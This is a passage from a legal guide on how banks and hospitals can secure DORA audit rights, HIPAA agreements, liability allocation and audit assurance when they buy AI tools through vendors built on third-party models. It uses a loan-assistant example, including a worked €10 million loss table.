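The clause does not stop the vendor from appointing the bank's audit firm as its auditor, provided the firm signs a confidentiality agreement. That could work in practice if Anthropic agreed to let the bank see the results. Without Anthropic's consent, the arrangement falls well short of the "unrestricted" access in DORA.

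The vendor's usual fallback is to hand over the developer's assurance reports, but OpenAI's May 2025 agreement classed its audit reports as confidential and let the customer share them only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents. Anthropic's direct terms restrict sharing in the same way as its Bedrock terms, so the bank has the same difficulty with both developers. Both developers permit disclosure required by law, but the vendor can't safely rely on that exception because DORA places its duties on the bank. The vendor should get written permission to share the reports before promising them.

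### Who can sign a DORA addendum

Large cloud companies have written addenda to fill these gaps. AWS has a DORA Financial Services Addendum that supplements its earlier addenda for financial firms. "Eligible customers" can request it from their account manager, but AWS does not publicly define "eligible". Microsoft offers its DORA addendum to "eligible financial entities". The addendum covers Microsoft's work with material subcontractors, monitoring and reporting, and extra termination rights for customers that disagree with a material change involving one of those subcontractors.

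Those words matter for the loan assistant because the software vendor holds the account with the host, and the bank, which is the financial entity, has no account for this product. On a plain reading of Microsoft's phrase, the vendor doesn't qualify. AWS's wording is broader, since the vendor is a customer, but the vendor needs to ask whether AWS will sign the addendum with it and whether the addendum gives any rights to the banks it serves.

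A bank that has signed a DORA addendum with AWS for its own systems should not assume that the addendum covers the loan assistant, which runs in the vendor's account under the vendor's agreement. AWS states in its customer agreement that it provides no support or services to a customer's end users unless a separate agreement obliges it to. The bank could ask AWS to extend the addendum to services that the bank uses through vendors.

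Developers' public documents contain less. Anthropic's commercial terms don't mention a DORA addendum, so a vendor has to ask for one. On its financial services page, OpenAI advertises protection for business data and controls over access, retention and compliance. These product features are useful, but they don't give the bank or its supervisor a right of inspection.

An AI company can offer more. DeepL, which sells machine translation, publishes a *DORA Addendum* that adds the missing terms on technology, termination and cooperation to its main agreement and data processing agreement. Together, the three documents are meant to satisfy article 30. The bank should still read all three, because DeepL leaves audit rights to the data processing agreement, and such an agreement may cover only personal data, as Anthropic's does. DeepL also has an easier task than a model developer that sells to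 other software companies, because banks buy its translation service directly.

### Who can sign a business associate agreement

OpenAI's arrangements for US patient data are much more accessible, because eligible organisations can accept a standard business associate agreement online without an enterprise contract. They need an established history of using the service, so a start-up building its first notes tool may find that it is "not eligible yet" and have to write to OpenAI. OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for ChatGPT Business, so a clinic can't use that product for patient data, whatever its settings.

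The agreement covers particular products and features. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the company's programming interface with modified retention, including its functions for transcribing speech and generating text. A notes tool built on those two functions would be covered. ChatGPT for Healthcare is also covered, but several of its features are not, including improved memory, which draws on a user's past chats, and scheduled tasks that respond to events in connected apps. Administrators can switch on some of these excluded features for work that involves no patient data. A feature listed as neither covered nor excluded is not automatically covered, so the vendor has to check each new feature before using it.

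OpenAI can also update its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) by itself, even though the guide forms part of the contract. A hospital should ask whether its vendor signed the agreement and have the vendor confirm that the tool's configuration still matches the guide.

Finding the right company to sign an agreement can be harder when a cloud company sells several developers' models. In *BAA for Azure Foundry models*, a Microsoft forum post, Tran (2026) asked how a health technology company could get a business associate agreement (BAA) for OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models in Foundry, with no data retention. Tran had found no public information on whom to contact. Anthropic itself handles the data for Claude in Foundry, so an agreement with Microsoft alone might not cover every model on Tran's list. One forum question doesn't show how common the problem is.

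European health data raises a different problem because the developers' standard terms don't describe customers sending it deliberately. The standard schedule to Anthropic's data processing addendum lists "None" for special categories of customer data, such as health data. OpenAI's equivalent states that no sensitive data is intended unless a user includes it unexpectedly. But consultation transcripts are health data, and hospitals send them on purpose. A vendor that uses either developer's own service for a European notes tool should have the schedule corrected before it sends any transcripts. Otherwise its contract will misdescribe the data, and the vendor will find it hard to argue that the agreed security measures were chosen with patients in mind.

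### Protection for the customer's customer

An addendum that a vendor can sign does not necessarily protect the hospital or bank that buys from the vendor. OpenAI's healthcare addendum addresses this arrangement explicitly. The November 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) used the term "Upstream Customer" for a hospital or other regulated organisation that buys from OpenAI's own customer. In it, OpenAI accepted that it might be a subcontractor, as it is when it supplies the vendor of a notes tool. The addendum also barred OpenAI from most uses of patient data that would be unlawful for the hospital itself.

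So the hospital's data was protected two contracts down, but the hospital's rights did not extend as far. OpenAI had to report security incidents to its customer, the vendor. It had to open its records to HHS, but not to the hospital. If the hospital wanted OpenAI to certify that it had destroyed the data after the contract ended, the vendor had to make the request.

Most references to upstream customers put duties on the vendor. The vendor had to test the service's accuracy for its own use, tell the hospital about the output's limitations and ensure that only qualified people used the service for healthcare. It also needed a written agreement requiring the hospital to comply with the law, and had to ensure that the hospital had not agreed to restrictions on patient data that might affect OpenAI's use of it. HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital for such restrictions, so a hospital that agreed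 to a patient's request could put its vendor in breach of a contract the hospital had never seen.

These duties are mostly sensible, and a careful hospital would want the vendor to do the testing anyway. But a clause can mention the hospital repeatedly without giving it anything to enforce. OpenAI's (2024) amendment with the company MQO Research even has a section headed "Audit Rights" that requires the *customer* to supply information to OpenAI on request. A hospital that searched its vendor's contracts for the word "audit" would find this section, but the right it grants belongs to OpenAI.

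OpenAI has since issued a newer healthcare addendum, so vendors should check how it treats upstream customers. They can put the same questions to any supplier that offers an addendum:

- May a vendor sign it if the vendor is not itself a bank or hospital?
- Do its rights extend to the vendor's regulated customers and their supervisors, by name or as a class?
- May the vendor pass on reports, notices and audit results?
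- Can the institution act itself, or must the vendor act for it?

If the answer to the second question is no, the addendum may still help the vendor keep its promises, but it doesn't satisfy DORA's condition that the subcontractor grant the bank the same rights as the vendor does.

### Why the terms stop where they do

Lawyers were studying this problem before anyone sold access to large language models. For *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), W. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden interviewed cloud companies, their customers and advisers such as law firms about which terms people negotiated and why. The main ones were liability, service levels, security and privacy, exit, changes to the service, and intellectual property. Large customers, including governments and banks, had the best chance of changing a standard contract, while smaller ones mostly had to accept it.

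Banks still negotiate over those subjects, but the law has strengthened their position on some of them. In 2012, a bank had to persuade each cloud company separately that its regulator's expectations deserved special treatment. DORA now gives every EU bank the same list of required terms, so a host that works from standard contracts can offer them all a single addendum. HIPAA had a similar effect. It prescribes most of a business associate agreement, so OpenAI can let customers sign one in a few clicks. These examples suggest that institutions that want more from developers are more likely to get it if many of them make the same request than if one drafts a clever clause.

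The vendor in the middle does not have the same advantage. The bank may be a very large customer of its own suppliers, but the developer's customer is the vendor, whose account may be small. Anthropic and AWS can each end their standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so a small vendor has little leverage to insist on special terms.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for treating customers alike. Many customers share the same machines and software, so a host can't easily change its security procedures for one of them, and an inspector examining one customer's systems may see another's data. AWS cited the shared nature of its service in its comments on the European Central Bank's draft guide to cloud outsourcing. It also asked the ECB to align the guide with DORA, to reduce confusion and cost, and argued that financial firms should still be able to choose the services that suit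 them. Keeping track of thousands of negotiated contracts would also be expensive, and customers would end up paying for it. A developer that applied one well-tested set of controls to everyone might well be safer than one that maintained a different set for each bank.

This argument is strong for security procedures and physical inspections. It is weaker for permission to share an audit report, advance notice of a change or a named contact for supervisors, since a supplier can provide all three without altering a shared system. An institution will do better to ask for these first.

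Disclaimers about output have a different explanation. A developer doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to summarise payslips or to write birthday messages, and an error could matter far more in one than in the other. It can't sensibly price a risk it can't assess, so it leaves the risk with the customer, who knows the use. Copyright risk is easier to assess, because the developer knows what it trained on and the same kind of claim can arise for every customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both agree to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over output, although both exclude some claims involving other companies' technology, which reduces the value to an application vendor. A developer has no similar basis for guaranteeing that an applicant's income is correct in one bank's loan file.

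Edwards and colleagues were more critical of developers' terms in *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024). In early 2023, they compared the terms of a sample of generative AI companies and some businesses that used their models, concentrating on copyright and data protection. They found that the companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social media platforms, although their own systems generated the content. The survey predates the current business contracts, whose promises on copyright answer part of the criticism, but the criticism still applies to accuracy. The developer chose the training data and released the model, so it can hardly claim to know nothing about why the model misreads handwriting, even if it can't foresee which bank the errors will harm.

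*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), a conceptual analysis rather than a survey of contracts, explains why the institution struggles to see any of this. Responsibility for an AI product is spread across several companies linked by flows of data, and each can see only part of the chain, up to what the paper calls its "accountability horizon". A bank often cannot see past its vendor. The EU now requires more disclosure through DORA's register and the AI Act's documentation duties, so the bank can learn the names of companies beyond the vendor, but those companies' contracts still reflect what each wanted from its immediate customer.

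### What lawyers report from negotiations in 2026

Lawyers who negotiate these contracts describe the same gap in responsibility, though their accounts are professional opinion based on their own clients' deals. Loeb & Loeb finds that vendors may accept responsibility for their own tool but decline to promise that the underlying model complies with the law or to take responsibility for its errors. The customer may have expected one company to take responsibility for the whole product, but under the contract no company does.

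In Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, Luke Scanlon reports that negotiations with financial firms can drag on when the supplier's tool relies on a frontier model. Developers often disclaim liability for accuracy, and suppliers try to pass the disclaimer on to customers. He recommends that customers ask to see the supplier's terms with the developer. If the supplier can't get adequate protection from the developer, it may have to bear the risk as part of the price, or the customer must allow for it in its own risk assessment and controls.

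National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) is tougher on vendors. It argues that customers should strike out disclaimers for third-party components because the vendor chose those components, and that the vendor should answer for its subprocessors because it is in the best position to check them. The first reason is persuasive. Building a credit product on a model with no guaranteed service level is the vendor's business decision, and the customer shouldn't bear the result by default. The second reason is too optimistic about small vendors. A small vendor may be the only company able to question the developer, but it still gets the same standard answers as everyone else. Liability gives it a reason to choose another model, but doesn't give it an audit right or the money to pay for a large failure.

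The pressure on vendors is likely to grow. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) predicts that financial firms will question technology suppliers more closely about security, governance, resilience and subcontracting, with demands that depend on the risk. A vendor can prepare by comparing each promise that banks usually request with the matching clause in its own supplier's contract. In the loan assistant example, the vendor would find the narrow audit right and the missing service level before the bank's lawyers did, while it could still ask the developer for an amendment or test a second model.

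The vendor can easily show the bank those terms when they are the standard ones on the developer's website. This is harder when the vendor has negotiated better terms, because a private amendment may be confidential. The vendor should ask for the amendment to include permission to show it to regulated customers.

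## Choosing a contract structure and dividing liability

Suppose the developer of the model behind the loan assistant refuses the vendor's request for an amendment. An ordinary flow-down clause would only put the vendor in breach of its contract with the bank. The bank and the vendor can leave the vendor liable for the duties the developer won't accept, obtain a right the bank can enforce directly against the developer, restructure the contracts so that the bank buys the model directly from the developer, or abandon this use of the model.

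### Making the vendor answer for everyone below it

The simplest change is to add a sentence making the vendor liable for its subcontractors' acts and omissions as if they were its own. An EU bank needs a similar term because the DORA subcontracting regulation requires its contract to make the vendor responsible for subcontracted services. The National Law Review suggests strengthening this promise with a liability cap that rises with the sensitivity of the data, a higher "supercap" for particular kinds of harm, indemnities outside the cap, and insurance that names the customer as an additional insured.

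A vendor's promise to answer for the developer's failures works for duties that end in a result or a payment. If the vendor promises 99.9% availability and the developer has an outage, the bank can claim against the vendor without working out whose fault it was. The promise does much less for access, because it can't make the developer admit inspectors. The vendor will also want a higher price for carrying a risk it can't pass on, and the bank can recover only what the vendor is able to pay.

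A practice note in the Solicitors Journal advises financial firms to reject any liability clause narrower than the protection the supplier has secured for itself. This rule works well for deciding which claims the clause should cover. If the developer defends the vendor against copyright claims, for instance, the vendor should do the same for the bank. But the rule is a poor guide to how much liability the vendor should accept, because the developer's cap usually depends on what the vendor pays for the model, not on what the bank could lose.

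### Giving the bank rights under the vendor's contract

In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party enforce a term of a contract if the contract says it may. The third party can also enforce a term that purports to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend this. The contract must identify the third party by name, class or description. "The vendor's customers that are regulated financial institutions, and their supervisors" would be enough. That description would also cover a bank that becomes a customer later, so the vendor needs the developer to agree to the term only once.

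The bank's claim is subject to the developer's liability cap and to most defences that the developer could have raised against the vendor. Once the bank has told the developer that it accepts the right, the vendor and developer normally need the bank's consent to remove it, but their contract can waive that requirement. An audit right under that contract will usually end when the contract ends.

Many commercial contracts exclude the 1999 Act in a standard clause near the end, so the vendor should look for that clause first. Whether this option is available also depends on the governing law. Scotland has its own statute, but Ireland has no general equivalent, and some American developers deal with European customers through Irish companies. This option suits a developer that would accept a limited right for a whole class of banks but won't sign a document with each one.

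### A direct agreement with the subcontractor

The construction industry has long had this problem. A company that buys a new office block usually has no contract with the engineer who designed the foundations, so the engineer signs a collateral warranty, a short contract promising the buyer that the design was done with proper skill. The warranty may also require the engineer to keep professional insurance. A bank that finances the building often gets a step-in right, which lets it take over the engineer's appointment if the property company fails.

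A model developer could sign a similar document with the bank that uses the loan assistant. The developer could agree to give the bank and its supervisor access, report incidents to the bank, and keep the service running for 90 days if the vendor became insolvent, as long as the bank paid for it. Unlike a third-party right, this agreement can survive the end of the vendor's contract, and it doesn't depend on a statute like the 1999 Act. Under English law, the developer would have to sign it as a deed or receive something in return, which can be £1.

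The main drawback is the amount of negotiation, and the comparison with construction is weakest here. An office block has a few dozen subcontractors and a handful of companies that want warranties, whereas an AI developer may supply thousands of vendors, each with its own customers. The developer will probably either refuse to give warranties or insist on its own form. It will also want to owe the bank no more than it owes the vendor, a limit that engineers commonly write into their warranties.

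A bank is more likely to get a direct contract with the model's developer if it already buys from the developer for other purposes, since it can ask to extend that contract to services it receives through named vendors. Small subcontractors are also more likely to agree. For example, a company that stores the vendor's logs might gladly sign a two-page agreement to keep the business. The vendor may itself object, because a bank that deals directly with the developer could decide it no longer needs the vendor.

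### Holding the host contract oneself

The bank can also open its own account with a cloud company and have the vendor install the application there. The model host then becomes the bank's direct supplier, so the bank can ask for the host's DORA addendum. A hospital can likewise sign the business associate agreement directly with the host. If the hospital using the notes tool held the Bedrock account and controlled its settings, the vendor would need the hospital's administrators to switch the tool to Claude Fable 5.2, which has a 30-day retention period.

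In a half-way version, the vendor keeps its software on its own servers and calls the model through the bank's account. The bank then has the contract with the host, but payslips pass through the vendor's systems, so the bank still needs the vendor's promises on security.

Under either version, the institution pays for each use of the model, and its own staff must manage permissions, capacity, logs and updates. A large bank with a cloud team can take this on, but a small hospital probably can't. The vendor has to support an installation that differs from all its others and may charge for doing so. On Bedrock, the bank would also have to accept the model developer's licence terms, including any restrictions on use.

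Deciding who is at fault is harder. When a summary is wrong, the vendor can blame the bank's settings and the host can blame the vendor's software, and the bank no longer has a single supplier responsible for everything. The contract with the vendor should therefore list the settings and model versions the vendor supports, and require the vendor to investigate every fault first, whatever the cause. The list also protects the bank under the AI Act, because swapping the model on its own initiative might count as a substantial modification and make the bank the provider.

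### Refusing the use, or part of it

If a supplier's upstream contracts prevent it from accepting appropriate liability, the Solicitors Journal suggests that the financial firm consider whether it has the right supplier. The law sometimes rules a supplier out. An EU bank should not buy the loan assistant if the developer refuses the audit rights that DORA requires, and a US hospital can't send patient data to a host that won't sign a business associate agreement.

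An institution that refuses a tool loses whatever savings it would have brought, and some staff will paste documents into a public chatbot instead. But the institution can often refuse only part of the product. The bank could use the assistant only to check which documents are missing and leave the income summary switched off, which might take the tool outside the stricter DORA rules. It could also ask the vendor to run the product on a second model whose host accepts the terms. The bank will get a better answer if it asks before choosing the product.

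### A flow-down clause with a fallback

A vendor that faces an all-or-nothing clause has an incentive to sign it and hope that nobody asks. A better clause makes it easy to admit the gap. This sample assumes that a schedule to the contract lists the duties:

> 1. The Supplier must put each duty in Schedule A into its contract with every subcontractor that handles Customer Data or that supplies or runs the Model, and must require each of them to do the same with its own subcontractors.
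> 2. If a subcontractor will not accept a duty in full, the Supplier must tell the Customer in writing at least 30 days before using that subcontractor for the Service. The notice must name the subcontractor and the duty, quote the terms that the subcontractor does accept, and state what the Supplier offers instead.
> 3. The Supplier must not use that subcontractor for the Service until the Customer accepts the offer in writing. If the Customer has not accepted it within 30 days, the Customer may end this agreement without charge.
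> 4. The Supplier may not offer a substitute for a duty that Schedule A marks as required by law.
> 5. The Supplier is responsible for each subcontractor's acts and omissions as if they were its own, even if the Customer has accepted a substitute.

In the earlier example, the bank has 30 days to object to a new subprocessor, but the vendor has only 15. In its notice, the vendor would quote the 15-day term and might offer to forward every announcement within one working day and to keep a second model ready in case the bank objects. The bank can then judge whether that is good enough. For subcontractors already in use, the bank should get these notices before it signs, because the DORA conditions apply at that point.

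Paragraph 4 is there because a substitute can't cure a breach of the law. The bank would mark the audit right as required by law for the loan assistant, but for the tool that drafts internal emails it could leave the right unmarked and accept an assurance report instead. The same clause can therefore serve both contracts, with different schedules.

In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, proposed giving contractors a similar choice in a draft clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that contractors could either pass the duties down or obtain attestations, which are statements from the companies below them confirming that they had implemented the requirements. Letson and colleagues caution that the second option relies heavily on the statements being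 accurate and complete. A developer may well prefer an attestation to a contract amendment because it can send the same one to every customer. But an attestation only covers what the developer does when it signs, so the bank should ask the vendor to renew it every year.

### Who pays for a €10 million failure

Suppose an update makes the loan assistant's model confuse gross and net pay. The bank approves loans that people can't afford, then has to review thousands of files and compensate borrowers, at a total cost of €10 million. The bank's contract caps the vendor's liability at €600,000, the vendor's yearly fee. The host, which in this chain is also the developer, has capped its liability to the vendor at €150,000, the amount the vendor pays for the model each year.

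If both suppliers are liable up to their caps, the vendor pays the bank €600,000 and recovers €150,000 from the host. The bank bears €9.4 million of the loss and the vendor €450,000. The host, whose update caused the failure, bears €150,000, or 1.5% of the loss. If the host's terms exclude liability for inaccurate output, as developers' terms often do, the vendor bears the full €600,000.

The table shows how other terms change the result. The host pays €150,000 in every row. In the last two rows, the vendor is insolvent and can pay its ordinary creditors five cents per euro.

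| Terms between bank and vendor | Bank receives | Bank bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of €600,000 | €600,000 | €9.4 million | €450,000 |
| Cap of €3 million (five years' fees) | €3 million | €7 million | €2.85 million |
| Cap of €600,000, plus an uncapped indemnity for €2 million of borrowers' claims | €2.6 million | €7.4 million | €2.45 million |
| Uncapped indemnity for the whole loss | €10 million | Nothing | €9.85 million |
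| Cap of €600,000, vendor insolvent | €30,000 | €9.97 million | Its creditors bear the shortfall |
| Uncapped indemnity for the whole loss, vendor insolvent | €500,000 | €9.5 million | Its creditors bear the shortfall |

Raising the cap moves the loss from the bank to the vendor and doesn't change the host's share. With the cap at €3 million, the vendor bears more than six times as much as before, with no extra income unless it raises its fee. A vendor that agrees to this without changing its own contract with the host either is well insured or has overlooked the added risk.

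The value of an indemnity depends on whose losses it covers. The National Law Review recommends exempting indemnities from the cap, but describes them as covering harm to third parties. In this example, such an indemnity would cover the €2 million that borrowers claim. The other €8 million, which the bank itself loses on bad loans and the file review, would stay under the cap. A bank that wants the indemnity to cover its own losses must write that into the clause, and few vendors with a €600,000 contract will agree.

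The uncapped indemnity is worth much less if the vendor becomes insolvent, which is likely after this kind of failure because a faulty model update can harm all the vendor's customers at once. If the vendor had ten banks on the same terms and all of them were harmed, it would owe €6 million, a full year's fees from all ten. The host's €150,000 cap would probably apply to the vendor's whole account, so the vendor would have to find the other €5.85 million itself.

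A direct agreement or third-party right helps only a little here. If the bank could claim the host's €150,000 itself, it would receive that sum on top of its €30,000 from the insolvent vendor, but would still bear €9.82 million of the loss. Without that right, the €150,000 would go into the vendor's estate and be shared among all its creditors. For a loss of this size, direct rights are useful mainly for access and continuity.

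Insurance can increase what the bank recovers, but a liability policy pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at €600,000, a €5 million policy would pay the bank no more than €600,000. Raising the cap to €5 million would give the bank a realistic prospect of recovering half its loss even if the vendor became insolvent. In the UK, a 2010 statute lets someone with a claim against an insolvent company pursue its insurer directly. The bank should check that the policy covers errors in AI output and whether the vendor's other customers would be claiming against the same €5 million.

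Reducing the loss may save the bank more than any of these clauses. Suppose the €10 million loss builds up evenly over ten weeks before anyone notices the fault. If loan officers check a sample of summaries against the original payslips and find the fault after two weeks, the loss is €2 million. The bank then bears €1.4 million under the original cap, compared with €7 million under the higher cap without checks.

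### What two sets of public clauses send to subcontractors

A bank or hospital can borrow from the contract terms that governments have published for buying AI. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies, which include many hospitals. They are a working document, not an official position. They place most duties on the "Supplier", which for the loan assistant would be the vendor. The buyer has a few duties, such as paying any outside auditor and indemnifying the supplier against claims over the buyer's data sets. The document has no flow-down clause and mentions subcontractors only in a drafting note.

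The supplier must ensure good governance of all the data sets used to develop the system, and the note on training data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to them. A vendor that built its product on someone else's model doesn't have that access, so it can't safely sign this clause unamended. The clauses are more useful for getting information from the supplier. Its technical documentation must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies, including the licences and other contracts that govern them. A hospital that used these clauses would have a right to learn about the upstream terms that vendors are often slow to show.

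In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells complains that the commentary published with the clauses gives little help in fitting them into the rest of the contract. This is a serious weakness for anyone managing a supply chain, because the rest of the contract must set the liability cap and the rules on subcontracting.

GSA tried much harder to bind companies further down the supply chain. Its June draft had separate flow-down clauses for four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) defines them as the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins objected in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*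 (2026) that contractors would have to secure compliance from AI companies that might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and drops the four roles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. An Nvidia executive had argued for this in the consultation, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the definition of a subcontractor includes companies that supply another subcontractor, so the duties can pass down through more than one contract.

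| | EU model clauses | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that subcontractors must accept | None expressly | The clause's duties, if they handle government data; some rules on foreign control need not pass to open-source components or fully open models |
| Proof about companies further down | Documentation of third-party models and the contracts for them | Flow-downs, attestations and records of due diligence |
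| Checks by the buyer | A yearly audit of the supplier, and another after any substantial modification | Automated tests of the model |
| If something goes wrong | The supplier must correct it immediately and tell the buyer | The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours |
| Liability | Indemnity for claims over intellectual property and data protection; no cap | Cost of removing the system after termination for cause, up to 25% of the order |

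Neither set would help much with the €10 million loss. The EU indemnity covers claims by third parties over infringed rights, but most of the bank's loss comes from bad loans. GSA's 25% applies only to the cost of taking the system out of use.

The GSA clause also overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, likewise makes terms unenforceable if a seller imposes them by having users click "I agree". A bank can copy such a clause, but it binds only the vendor. The developer's terms still govern its contract with the vendor, so a vendor that accepts the clause without amending that contract will have conflicting obligations to the bank and the developer.

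GSA's rule is the better one to borrow for duties about data, because it would bind both the loan assistant's developer and the cloud company beneath it, which both handle payslips. It works less well for duties about the model's behaviour. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially worsens the model's output. But if AWS hosts the model and the model's developer never sees the data, that developer is not a subcontractor under the clause and has no duty to tell the contractor. The sample clause above therefore also covers any subcontractor that supplies the model. Even so, a developer whose only contract is with AWS is bound only if AWS agrees to pass the duty on.

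## Using audit rights at each layer

Even if every contract behind the loan assistant has an audit clause, the bank must still decide whom to send, what to ask for, and how far it can rely on other people's inspections. Under article 30(3)(e) of DORA, audit is part of a wider right to monitor a supplier's performance continuously. The bank's auditors may enter and inspect, and may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must cooperate fully. The right is "unrestricted", but under article 28 the bank chooses in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover, according to the risk.

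### When a bank may rely on someone else's audit

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) specifies the written policy that every EU bank must have for ICT services supporting critical or important functions. Before signing, the bank must assess whether the supplier accepts terms that make audits, including on-site audits, "effectively possible". After signing, the bank must include the service in its audit plan.

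Article 8(2) lists the ways a bank can check a supplier. The bank can use its internal auditors or appoint an outside firm. "Where appropriate", it can also join a pooled audit, in which several customers inspect a supplier together, or use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. The Commission's explanation of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, confirms that using internal or appointed auditors is the normal method.

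Under article 8(3), a bank may not "over time" rely solely on certificates and suppliers' reports. The regulation doesn't define the period, so a bank might be able to defend relying solely on a report in the first year of a contract but would struggle to in the fifth. This limit doesn't apply to pooled audits. Even a bank that does its own audits must meet eight conditions to use certificates and reports. The table applies these conditions to an assurance report from the loan assistant's developer.

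| Condition in article 8(3) | What the bank needs |
|---|---|
| (a) The supplier's audit plan is satisfactory | A list of the services the developer's auditors will examine, and when |
| (b) The scope covers the systems and key controls the bank has identified, and the bank ensures regulatory compliance | The bank's own list, including the service that receives payslips |
| (c) The bank keeps assessing the contents and checks that they are not obsolete | Someone with time to read each new report |
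| (d) Future versions will cover key systems and controls | A commitment from the developer, or at least a check of each new edition |
| (e) The auditor is suitable | Information about the auditor's skills and experience |
| (f) The audit follows recognised standards and tests whether key controls work in operation | More than a description of the controls |
| (g) The bank has a contractual right to request changes to the scope | A clause that binds the developer |
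| (h) The bank has a contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its discretion | A clause that binds the developer |

Developers often offer reports in place of inspections, but under condition (h) the bank may use the reports only if it also has the right to inspect. DORA allows alternative assurance to protect a supplier's other clients. This probably fits with condition (h) if the alternative changes how an audit takes place, for instance by having a neutral firm examine shared machines. A contract that replaced every inspection with a yearly report would be much harder to reconcile with the condition.

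These conditions most obviously apply to the vendor, the bank's own supplier, but under recital 5 the policy should also apply to subcontractors that provide ICT services supporting critical functions, or material parts of those services. For the loan assistant, that would include the developer and the cloud company. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but this one supports the broad reading of Regulation 2025/532's requirement that subcontractors grant the same audit rights as the vendor. A bank that accepts the developer's report through its vendor should therefore apply all eight conditions to that report.

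### Reading an assurance report

Suppliers commonly offer SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and ISO 42001 certificates as evidence. Accountants write SOC 2 reports after examining a service company's controls under an American reporting standard. Outside bodies issue the ISO certificates to companies that meet international standards for managing information security (ISO 27001) and AI (ISO 42001).

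| | What the auditor examines | What the customer usually receives | What it reveals about a payslip summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing | A long report with the auditor's opinion, tests and results | Who could have reached the payslip, but usually not whether the summary is right |
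| ISO 27001 | The company's system for managing information security | A short certificate; the list of controls behind it may be available on request | Whether the company manages security systematically |
| ISO 42001 | The company's system for managing AI, including responsibilities, risk assessment and development processes | A short certificate, as for ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a process for assessing its AI, but not how well the model reads payslips |

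A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so of the two, only Type 2 can satisfy condition (f). An ISO auditor checks that a company follows its own procedures, but the certificate doesn't show which controls the auditor tested. A bank that wants to use the certificate for condition (f) should ask for the audit report behind it.

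The bank should check the report's scope first. A developer may sell a chat product, a programming interface and an agent that operates software, but its report may cover only some of them. The loan assistant uses the programming interface, so a report on only the chat product is of little use to the bank, even though both run the same model.

The report also has to cover the right period. If it covers January to June 2026 and the bank signs in December, no independent auditor has tested the controls for the five months in between. Suppliers often cover those months with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The letter is the supplier's own assurance, so the bank should give it less weight than the auditor's tests.

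The auditor usually lists the exceptions, meaning the tests that failed, near the back of the report. Suppose the auditor checked 25 employees who had left the developer and found that two could still log in a week later. The auditor may still give a favourable overall opinion, perhaps because other controls would have stopped them. But the bank needs to know whether those accounts could open customers' text. It should ask the vendor to find out, and record the answer with the developer's explanation.

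A report can also leave out subcontractors. Under the "carve-out" method, a developer's SOC 2 report excludes the cloud company that runs its servers and lists the controls that the developer assumes the cloud company has. The bank then needs the cloud company's own report and has to check that it covers the same services and includes those controls, because two favourable reports could otherwise contain no evidence about the machines that store the payslips.

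SOC 2 reports usually list controls that customers must operate, such as keeping access keys secret and removing former employees' access. The developer's customer is the vendor, so the bank should send that list to the vendor and ask for proof of each item. If the vendor leaves its access key in a public code repository, even good security at the developer won't protect the payslips.

### Why an audit of servers says little about a model

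In the earlier €10 million example, an update makes the loan assistant confuse gross and net pay, so its summaries are wrong. The developer could still pass a thorough security audit that week because its controls worked. Its staff approved the update through the proper process, the servers stayed up and no outsider read a payslip.

An audit of servers checks a company's practices against written rules, such as encrypting stored data or requiring two people to approve a change. No such rule can guarantee that a model will summarise every payslip correctly, so auditors have to measure how often it is right on documents like the bank's, and measure again when the model changes. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a similar difficulty for governance, because models update continuously instead of in fixed releases, draw on inputs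 that the regulated firm did not create, and behave probabilistically.

The measurement also needs a suitable sample. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the assistant gets fewer than about 1% wrong. But errors may be concentrated among applicants who work variable hours. If those applicants make up 5% of the total, her sample will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 summaries are correct, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate for that group is below about 18%. She needs a separate, larger sample of their files, which she can draw only if the bank records which applicants work variable hours.

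Security audits are still worth having because the bank needs to know who can open a payslip. But if the bank tells its board that "the AI supplier has been audited", it should also say whether any audit covered the AI itself.

### What an auditor of the loan assistant needs

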